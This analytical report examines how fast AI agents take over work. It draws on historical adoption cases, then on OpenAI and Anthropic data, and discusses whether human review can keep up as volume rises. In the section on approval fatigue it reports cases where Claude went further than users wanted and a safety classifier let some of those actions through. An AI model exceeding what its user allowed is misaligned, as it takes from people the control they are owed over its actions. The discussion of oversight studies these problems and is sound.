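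Once trading in Bund futures had moved, it was hard to win back. Fifteen years later, LIFFE's new owner was preparing to relaunch the contract against Eurex, which still dominated the market (Parsons and Watkins, *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures*).

### The cases people remember

The Bund is famous because it moved so quickly. When Eurex tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade a few years later, it again offered electronic trading, along with large rebates for its biggest customers, but it won only a trivial share in its first months. The Chicago exchange had cut its fees before Eurex arrived, and Eurex had no friendly banks to send it large orders. Pirrong concludes that shifts like the Bund's are the exception.

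Broader collections of cases are a better guide to the usual pace, and Manuelli and Seshadri cite two. Across 21 innovations, adoption took an average of about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%. In a study of 265, most took 15 to 30 years. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, while steam locomotives took 54. These collections are probably biased too, since this time can't be measured for innovations that never reached 90%.

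By the same measure, even the shift in Bund trading was slower than its reputation suggests. The DTB's market share passed 10% by 1993 at the latest and 90% in mid-1998, so the shift took at least four and a half years, though people remember the last few months, when the outcome became obvious.

AT&T would count as a slow adopter in any such list, although its cutovers were abrupt.

### Which conditions apply to AI agents?

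Physical equipment slowed all three changes to some degree. AT&T had to rebuild its exchanges, a farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 could get a better one only by buying another, and American traders couldn't use Frankfurt's screens from the US until a US regulator allowed the terminals in 1997. Firms adopting AI agents mostly don't face this obstacle. A firm can rent an agent that runs on someone else's computers, and can often switch to a better model without replacing any equipment. It still has to connect the agent to its own systems, but it can test the connection on a few cases instead of ordering machinery years in advance.

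Agents also resemble the Farmall more than the Fordson, because the same model can write code, answer customers and read contracts. One improved release can therefore make many tasks worth handing over at about the same time. Within a particular job, though, there may still be tasks that agents can't do, just as the Fordson couldn't cultivate row crops. If an agent can settle ordinary billing disputes but can't telephone a customer or inspect a damaged product, a company may keep staff for the remaining work, as farms kept horses.

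London's Bund market finally collapsed because traders needed to be where everyone else was trading. Firms choosing whether to use AI agents mostly don't have that need. The billing firm's agent is no worse at settling disputes if every rival uses people. This could change where firms deal with each other through agents, for example if suppliers gave their best prices or fastest replies only to buyers whose agents could negotiate with theirs. Competition also pushes firms to follow their rivals, but a firm that adopts agents late does not see its existing staff get worse at their work, whereas traders in London saw their market get worse.

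Interdependence applies to agents too, and is probably the strongest reason to expect delays. Writing about AI before agents were in wide use, Feigenbaum and Gross draw on a distinction between applications that fit into an existing process, such as detecting fraudulent payments, and those that require a firm to redesign the process around them. An agent that can use the same screens and forms as a clerk requires less redesign than the dial telephone did, since customers don't have to learn anything new. But the clerk may also do work outside the job description, much as operators helped callers who were lost. A firm that hasn't identified this work could switch to agents quickly and discover afterwards that it was no longer being done.

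A firm can send one dispute to an agent and the next to a person, just as a trader could send one order to London and the next to Frankfurt, so it has no technical need to move all its cases at once. A small telephone exchange had good reason to change everyone's service together, because its subscribers shared the same equipment and directory. If a firm still moves everything at once, the more likely reason is that keeping staff for the remaining cases costs more than it saves.

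## How fast are AI agents taking over work now?

Some of the most detailed records of people handing work to AI agents come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell agents and employ some of their keenest users, so their staff probably switch earlier than most workers will. Their figures also measure different things. At the billing firm, capability would be the agent's success rate on test disputes, use would be the hours that clerks keep it running, and delegation would be the share of disputes it settles. Job loss would begin only when the firm employed fewer clerks. Any of these can rise suddenly while the others rise slowly or not at all.

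| Evidence | What it measures | Does it show a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation | Use | Very fast growth, with no clear break |
| Researchers' requests for help from colleagues at OpenAI | Delegation | A decline, with no clear switching date |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | Capability, mixed with choices about what to delegate | Two dates are too few to tell |
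| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Delegation | Yes, though the method may exaggerate it |
| Length of Claude Code's longest runs | Use | No |
| Main AI tool of OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting staff | Use | Yes, but from one AI tool to another |
| Survey of freelancers in Nairobi | Use, and modelled exposure to AI | One survey can't tell |

### Agent hours and staff hours

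In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long its agents ran, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, presents it as more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours, added up over agents that run at the same time, including any that other agents start. Three agents that each spend a workday on the same dead end therefore add three workdays to the total, while an agent that does a person's afternoon of work in ten minutes adds almost nothing.

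If agents and staff were nearly level at the start of June, agent time doubled about every seven weeks until mid-August. If agents started further behind, their time doubled faster. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher a day. If that is an October average and comparable with the August figure, growth had slowed to a doubling every ten weeks. Agents overtook people on this measure within weeks, but any quantity that keeps growing by the same percentage will pass a fixed mark quickly, and the work doesn't change in any particular way when the two are equal.

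The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Running time less than doubled over the same period. OpenAI mentions a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason for the rise, so the dollar figures probably exaggerate how much more work researchers were delegating.

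Some researchers use AI agents far more than others. Those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day in August and $23,000 in October, roughly ten times the median in both months. The researchers all work for the same company and presumably have access to much the same agents. If their readiness to delegate varies this much, a handover could be slow even inside one organisation.

### Questions that colleagues no longer get

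OpenAI's best evidence of a handover concerns help with technical problems. Several teams held office hours for researchers having trouble with their experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, and that one team stopped the sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

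This resembles what Jones saw at Anthropic, when new hires took their questions to Claude. Seeing the same pattern at a second company is useful, but the evidence has similar weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't report how often the agents' answers were right, and people could also have asked fewer questions because the research systems had become easier to use. OpenAI describes a decline over the year but doesn't identify a point when people stopped asking.

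### What agents finish alone

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents succeed without any intervention. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October this rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the increase could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to keep for themselves, rather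 than from better agents.

Taken at face value, the increases are very fast. The log-odds of success rose by about 1.8 a year for the shorter tasks and 2.2 a year for the longer ones. By comparison, Mertens and colleagues measured 0.41 a year for written work, and METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 implies about 1.2.

The same percentages give a rough test of whether AI progress at OpenAI looks like a rising tide or a crashing wave. In October, success fell from 46% in the shorter band to 35% in the longer one, where tasks are roughly twice as long. Doubling the length would lower success only to about 44% with the slope in Mertens and colleagues' own data, but to 38% with the slope they found in METR's data. OpenAI's research tasks therefore look more like METR's software tasks, where agents become good at short tasks well before long ones. If researchers delegate long tasks only when they expect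 the agent to succeed, the true difference between short and long tasks is even larger.

Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, goes too far in calling this a 75% failure rate.

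If agents keep improving at the pace seen in the two-to-four-hour tasks, they would take about 16 months to become as good at this coding as they now are at monitoring. A research team that required the same success rate for both kinds of work would hand them over more than a year apart. OpenAI's reported usage fits this pattern. Between January and August, the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

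Researchers at OpenAI still criticize the agents' judgement. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, they complained about "AI slop" and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key ideas for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also identifies leading agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, though it leaves open whether this would prevent AI from improving itself.

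### When more money stops favouring people

According to METR (2026), AI agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because extra spending on agents reaches diminishing returns sooner than extra spending on people. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally well the agent's "expenditure horizon".

This horizon could grow abruptly. Suppose people's progress on a research problem rises with the square root of the budget, so four times the money buys twice the progress. Suppose also that agents make three times as much progress with the first dollar, but their progress rises only with the budget to the power of 0.3.

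| Exponent for agents (0.5 for people) | Budget below which agents do better |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | $243 |
| 0.40 | About $59,000 |
| 0.45 | About $3.5 billion |
| 0.50 | Agents do better at every budget |

Each step in the table is a modest improvement in how well agents use extra money, but together the steps take agents from the smallest experiments to every project a company could afford. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether agents will improve this way, but METR expects that at some point the two curves will no longer cross.

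Progress may also be speeding up. The Rundown AI reports a separate METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If the agents in the earlier example with widely spread thresholds improved 1.9 times as fast, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in a little over two and a half years instead of about five. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An employer could have the same difficulty and find out late that an agent has passed its threshold.

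### The work that Claude leads

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to estimate how much of all the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

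*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. To measure this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

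By Anthropic's estimate, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is the closest this evidence comes to showing a sudden handover. But Anthropic's way of counting could make a gradual change look abrupt. If each task had a score from 0 to 100 for Claude's involvement, and Claude "led" any task scoring above 80, then moving a quarter of the work from 75 to 85 would raise the index by 25 points, although each of those tasks had changed only a little. The estimate also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Because the tasks come from July's records, it may miss work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

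Anthropic's figures on code look even more dramatic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which covers Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote a small share of the code entering the company's production systems before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The article's text puts the current share at more than 80%, while its headline puts it at more than 90%.

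Whether Claude writes 80% or 90% of the code matters because engineers were also shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude's share and the eightfold increase cover the same code, a share of 80% means people write 1.6 times as much as an engineer shipped in 2024, while a share of 90% means they write 0.8 times as much. So Claude could write most of the code while people write more than before, less than before or about the same. These figures don't show whether people can review eight times as much code.

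### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works, for customers as well as staff, before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed in late 2025. But the length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

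That increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic argues that autonomy would have jumped with each release if it depended only on capability. The company suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

The smooth trend is good evidence that no single release changed everyone's behaviour, but weak evidence about individual users, because many people switching abruptly on different dates also produce a smooth curve, as the four billing firms did. The programmer Simon Willison did notice a jump during this period. He wrote in January that the models released in November felt like an inflection point, where small improvements had crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026). The longest runs became somewhat shorter after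 mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so the measure also depends on who is using the product.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

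That seems plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who already trust agents may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. Automatic approval removes the checks along the way, which makes the work more like an AI chain, though someone may still check the finished code.

Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise complex work less closely. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

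### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that people could give agents more autonomy than they do. As evidence, it cites the smooth trend and its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

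Anthropic also contrasts the longest runs, of about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since a fast agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. In addition, few employers would hand over a task at which the agent fails half the time, so what looks like unused capability to the agent's developer may just be too unreliable for customers.

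If the overhang is real, handovers could speed up even without further improvement in the models. The speedup would be gradual if people learn to trust agents one session at a time. But an employer could also stop requiring staff to approve each action, and make that change for everyone in a day.

### Beyond the programmers

Departments at OpenAI adopted agents at different times and speeds. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks the share of employees' AI-generated tokens that came from the agent Codex rather than the chatbot ChatGPT. The average share was under 10% through August 2025. Among engineers, it rose gradually and passed half by December. Among legal, finance and recruiting staff, it passed half around April 2026, after a much faster rise. By then the agent had improved, and these staff could learn from colleagues who already used it.

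This is the clearest case of an abrupt switch within an organisation, but the staff switched from one AI tool to another. Counting tokens also exaggerates the change, because agents produce so many of them. If a lawyer has 20 chats of 1,000 tokens each and gives an agent one job that produces 100,000 tokens, 83% of her tokens come from the agent. Not all of this work had previously been done by other people, either. More than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, which was often outside their job description.

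At other organisations, the number of non-developers using Codex each week rose 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The starting number was low, and someone who used the agent once in a week counted the same as someone who had handed over half their job.

A better sign of delegation is whether people connect agents to their firm's own records and tools. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that plugins, which make such connections, are used by 9% of weekly users at typical firms, 21% at what OpenAI calls frontier firms, and 95% inside OpenAI. An agent without access to customer accounts can draft a reply about a refund but can't issue the refund, so most users at typical firms have probably not handed over tasks like issuing refunds. In early 2026, agents were also still concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic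 examined. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Freelance work is a good place to look for sudden handovers, because a client can give the next job to an agent without dismissing anyone. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) models how far AI could change four kinds of online freelancing: writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development. The model estimates high disruption in all four but a smaller threat to livelihoods, partly because AI also saves freelancers time on unpaid tasks. Latif compared these estimates with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviews with 20 of them. The freelancers described growing competition and changes in how they worked.

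The study doesn't show whether clients switched suddenly. Showing this would require records of jobs and pay in each occupation before and after AI passed some level of quality. Freelancers can also change occupation, so a fall in writing jobs would overstate the harm to writers who switched. Latif cites earlier research in which many people who worked with text began bidding for programming jobs because ChatGPT had made coding easier.

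None of these figures measures job loss. National employment totals might not reveal an abrupt handover either, just as they hid the telephone operators' local losses for a decade. Detecting one would require employment records from individual workplaces and the date each began using agents.

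## Can people still review the work when its volume jumps?

A firm can let agents write its code or settle its disputes and still have people check the results. Whether people can keep up depends partly on how much there is to check. Anthropic's engineers, for example, were shipping eight times as much code a day in 2026 as in 2024, and reviewers would have to read it.

A team's oversight capacity is the number of reviewers times the hours each can spend reviewing, divided by the hours a competent review takes. Five reviewers with two hours each per day can complete 10 one-hour reviews a day.

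Suppose a team can review 10 items a day, at an hour each, and the work arriving rises from 8 items a day to 16. If the team reviews everything at that pace, its backlog grows by 6 items a day. After 20 working days, 120 items are waiting, and a new one waits 12 working days for review. To avoid a backlog, the team could review at most 62.5% of the items and let the rest through unreviewed. It could also cut each review from an hour to 37.5 minutes. The firm would then record every item as reviewed by a person, although none of the reviews met the team's own standard.

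Delays grow well before the team reaches its limit, because work arrives unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random, review times vary randomly and the team works like a single reviewer. The average time from submission to a finished review is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) days, with capacity and arrivals both measured in items per day.

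| Items arriving each day (capacity 10) | Average time to a finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

The team can't save an idle hour on a quiet day for a busy one, so the closer it is to its limit, the longer it takes to clear the backlog after each busy spell. The average delay would quadruple if the load rose from 8 items to 9.5, which a manager who saw the team handle 8 comfortably might not expect.

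### Why the speed of the jump matters

Suppose the firm hires four more reviewers to raise its capacity to 18 items a day, and recruiting and training them takes six months (about 125 working days). If the work doubles on the day hiring begins, 750 items are waiting when the new reviewers start, and clearing them at two a day takes another year and a half. If the work instead doubles steadily over a year, the backlog peaks at about 60 items and is cleared just over two weeks after the new reviewers start. The hiring and the final volume are the same in both cases.

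The six-month figure is invented, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why training is hard to rush. It models the capacity to verify as time multiplied by experience. People gain experience by doing the work, so extra hours from newcomers add little capacity at first.

A handover can also free people to review. If the five reviewers used to spend their other six hours a day doing the task themselves, they could now review all day and get through 40 items. But the firm would save nothing on their wages. If it kept only two of them, they could review 16 items a day, as many as arrive, with no spare time to catch up after a busy day. And if the three who left were the most experienced, so that a review now took 75 minutes, the remaining two could review only 80% of the items.

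### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a jump in volume at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

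Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The team credits AI with an increase of between 1.5-fold and the full 2.09-fold. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

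Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the extra work.

| For every 100 pull requests before the jump | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase was about what you'd expect from the larger number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for commenting seems to have been fixed. However, reviewers can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, and AI reviewers may have dealt with small problems that people used to comment on. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose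 from about 19% to 84%.

The company's delays also look like those of an overloaded queue. Before the increase, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped written human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers.

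Developers at a company that gave them unlimited AI budgets doubled their output over ten months rather than overnight, yet careful human review still didn't grow nearly as fast as the work.

### What a stable revert rate shows

When a change breaks something, engineers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

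He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If reduced human review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would have undone more of them. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or people's comments may never have prevented many such failures, in which case the company lost little by giving them up. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

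But engineers revert only the faulty changes they notice. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a serious fault and engineers notice half of them, so they revert 1% of changes. If the share with faults doubles to 4%, but engineers notice only a quarter because fewer people read the code, the revert rate is still 1%, while the share of changes with unnoticed faults rises from 1% to 3%. With the company's growth in volume, there would be about 9 unnoticed faults in the time it used to take to make 100 changes, up from 1.

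Engineers can also fix a fault without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones in AI-written code. A stable revert rate is also weak evidence that code that works today will be easy to change next year.

### Reviews that take longer

A competent review may also take longer as the volume rises. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI was in wide use, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. More reported seeing oversized changes more often (60%) than less often (13%), and 49% said that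 authors were more often unable to explain their changes, while 26% said this happened less often.

One reviewer told the researchers that they used to check code less rigorously when they knew its author was reliable, but that they now have to check every change as closely as they would an intern's. If oversized and unexplained changes made each review take 75 minutes instead of 60, the example team's capacity would fall from 10 reviews to 8 just as the number it needed to do rose to 16.

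AI has also made some parts of reviewing easier. Of the developers surveyed, 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and 20% said more often. But 47% also said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Another developer, describing the pressure from authors, said "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Only 9% of the people invited took part, so the survey may over-represent developers with strong feelings about reviewing.

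### Approving without reading

An agent that asks permission for each action also gives its reviewer hundreds of small requests to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

That figure could come from either careful or careless users. Suppose a user rejects 70 of 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. An attentive user would reject all 10 dangerous requests and 60 others they disliked. A user who rejected requests at random would stop fewer than one dangerous action on average. Both would accept 93%. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know how often people reject dangerous requests.

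Anthropic responded by letting an AI classifier approve most of the actions that could do real damage. Its fast first stage is tuned to block anything doubtful, and on its own would block 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 850 in every 10,000. A second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocks, which reduces the false alarms to about 40 but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

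In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the classifier is much safer than letting the agent act freely, but is not a substitute for careful human review where mistakes have serious consequences. It is probably an improvement for someone who has been clicking "approve" without reading.

People who build AI may be giving up on close reading too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that the volume of AI work will overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors pick some contributions and ask the people responsible to explain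 them without AI help. If nobody can explain a contribution, work on it would stop until somebody can.

Auditing a sample takes far less time than reviewing everything, but it works only for common problems. If 10% of a company's contributions are ones that nobody understands, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 1%, the chance is 18%.

### Verification as the scarce input

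*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts this shortage at the centre of its theory. A firm gains by automating a task once an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result only if verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. More computing power and knowledge keep reducing the cost of automation, but the cost of verification depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

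Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. It ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running to years for an investment. Experienced people can judge a result sooner, but they are more expensive. If a senior reviewer works twice as fast as a junior one and earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

The paper uses the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm gains by releasing unchecked work from these tasks, while other people bear part of the risk. As agents get cheaper, more tasks enter the zone unless verification gets cheaper too.

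The theory is plausible, and the company that He and colleagues studied did release more work without human review. But the paper that presents the theory measures neither cost, and its claim that human verification will stay scarce follows partly from how it defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, the model counts it as execution, which machines can do, rather than verification. Only the checks that still need people remain in the scarce category, so how severe the shortage becomes depends on how quickly machines take over the others.

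### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are quickly taking over the work of finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, found 71.9% of the bugs within its five most important comments, for about $3 a change. The best result in February was 47.7%, from Opus 4.6.

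The bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had caught half of them before the change went in and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the original reviewers and the AI together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. These figures can also be used to estimate what happens when people can't keep up.

| Share of changes that people review | Bugs caught without AI | Bugs caught if Opus 5 also reviews everything |
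|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 82% |
| 62.5% | 31% | 78% |
| 0% | 0% | 72% |

These estimates assume that people pick changes to review at random and that somebody acts on every correct AI comment. If both are true, AI review more than makes up for the lost human reviews. This is strong evidence that a higher volume of changes doesn't by itself have to make code worse, and newer models may do even better.

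However, the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and it doesn't measure how many of the AI's comments are wrong. Opus 5 makes about six comments on each change, so 16 changes a day would produce about 100. If a person needed three minutes to judge each comment, that would take half of the example team's ten hours of daily review time.

AI reviewers also do worse on large changes, which become more common when AI writes the code. On two large private codebases, their performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there could be found only by someone who knew the project beyond the change itself. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI was better at finding severe bugs, so Yang and colleagues recommend using both, with more effort on complex changes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds that AI checking AI can create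 false confidence if both have the same blind spots.

AI review hasn't yet solved the problem for the developers that Newman and colleagues surveyed. 78% said it made their reviews better and 68% said it made them faster, but those who used it found keeping up slightly harder than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI. But a backlog can also grow even when reviews get faster. If AI halved the time per review, the team in the example could review 20 items a day. That would be enough if 16 items arrived each day, but not if the number rose 3.1-fold, from 8 to about 25.

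AI reviewers can also find problems faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic, which uses its models to search for security flaws, says in Help Net Security's article *Anthropic* that the volunteers and staff who maintain open-source software have become a major bottleneck. The models write detailed reports of flaws, but the maintainers still have to assess and fix them.

### Proofs instead of reviews

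A proof could remove the need to read the code. In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must do and then proves mathematically that it does. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Mistakes in the AI's attempted proofs don't matter, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

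Formal verification is now practical for some real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The guarantees cover only 239 entry points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs won't crash or misuse memory, but they could still give a wrong answer.

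Proofs also change what people have to review. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, the statement of what the program must do. It argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. In mathematics, that can be a small job, since Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state. Experts needed months to verify the theorem's 129-page proof from 1995. For Claude's version, Anthropic could leave the proof itself to a proof checker and separately confirm that it proved the right statement.

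For the billing firm, a useful specification might require that a refund never exceed what the customer paid. A person could review that rule once and it would apply to every later version of the software, so the time spent reviewing it would not grow with the amount of code the agents wrote. But nobody has a specification for whether a particular customer deserves a refund, so the firm would still need someone to judge a sample of the agent's decisions.

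## Who catches errors once people stop doing the task?

Review before release is only one way to catch mistakes. A clerk who settles a billing dispute may notice her own mistake, or a colleague, customer or auditor may find it later. When an AI agent takes over the task, the firm loses some of these checks, so more errors can go undetected even if the agent makes fewer.

Suppose people get 2% of cases wrong and the firm catches 80% of their errors, while the agent gets 1% wrong and the firm catches 30%. Undetected errors then rise from 0.4% of cases to 0.7%. The table shows one way this could happen. In both columns, customers complain about a quarter of the errors that reach them, and auditors find one in 15 of the rest. The agent's 100 errors exclude any it caught by checking its own work.

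| Errors per 10,000 cases | People settle the disputes | The agent settles the disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 100 |
| The clerk notices | 60 | 0 |
| Colleagues notice | 83 | 0 |
| Customers complain about | 14 | 25 |
| Auditors find | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody notices | 40 | 70 |

When the clerk stops doing the task, her own checks end, but her colleagues may still catch errors. If people in accounts still post the refunds, and notice the same share of the agent's errors as they did of the clerk's, 29 errors go undetected, fewer than before the handover. The figure of 70 is for a firm that has also handed over the posting of refunds. The danger depends on how much of the surrounding work the firm hands over at the same time, and under the chaining model, firms have a reason to hand over neighbouring steps together.

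Complaints and audits come late. In the example, 100 wrong decisions reach customers instead of 57. Complaints are also one-sided, because a customer who receives too large a refund will probably keep quiet. Known errors are a poor guide to quality, as the software company's revert rate was. The billing firm used to know of 160 errors and now knows of 30, which looks like a fivefold improvement even though more wrong decisions reach customers.

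To get back to 0.4%, the firm would have to catch 60% of the agent's errors or reduce its error rate to about 0.57%. Catching 60% may be easier than it sounds, because an agent may make the same mistake every time a certain kind of case comes up, while people's mistakes tend to be scattered. Someone who finds one example can search the records for the others and fix them all.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

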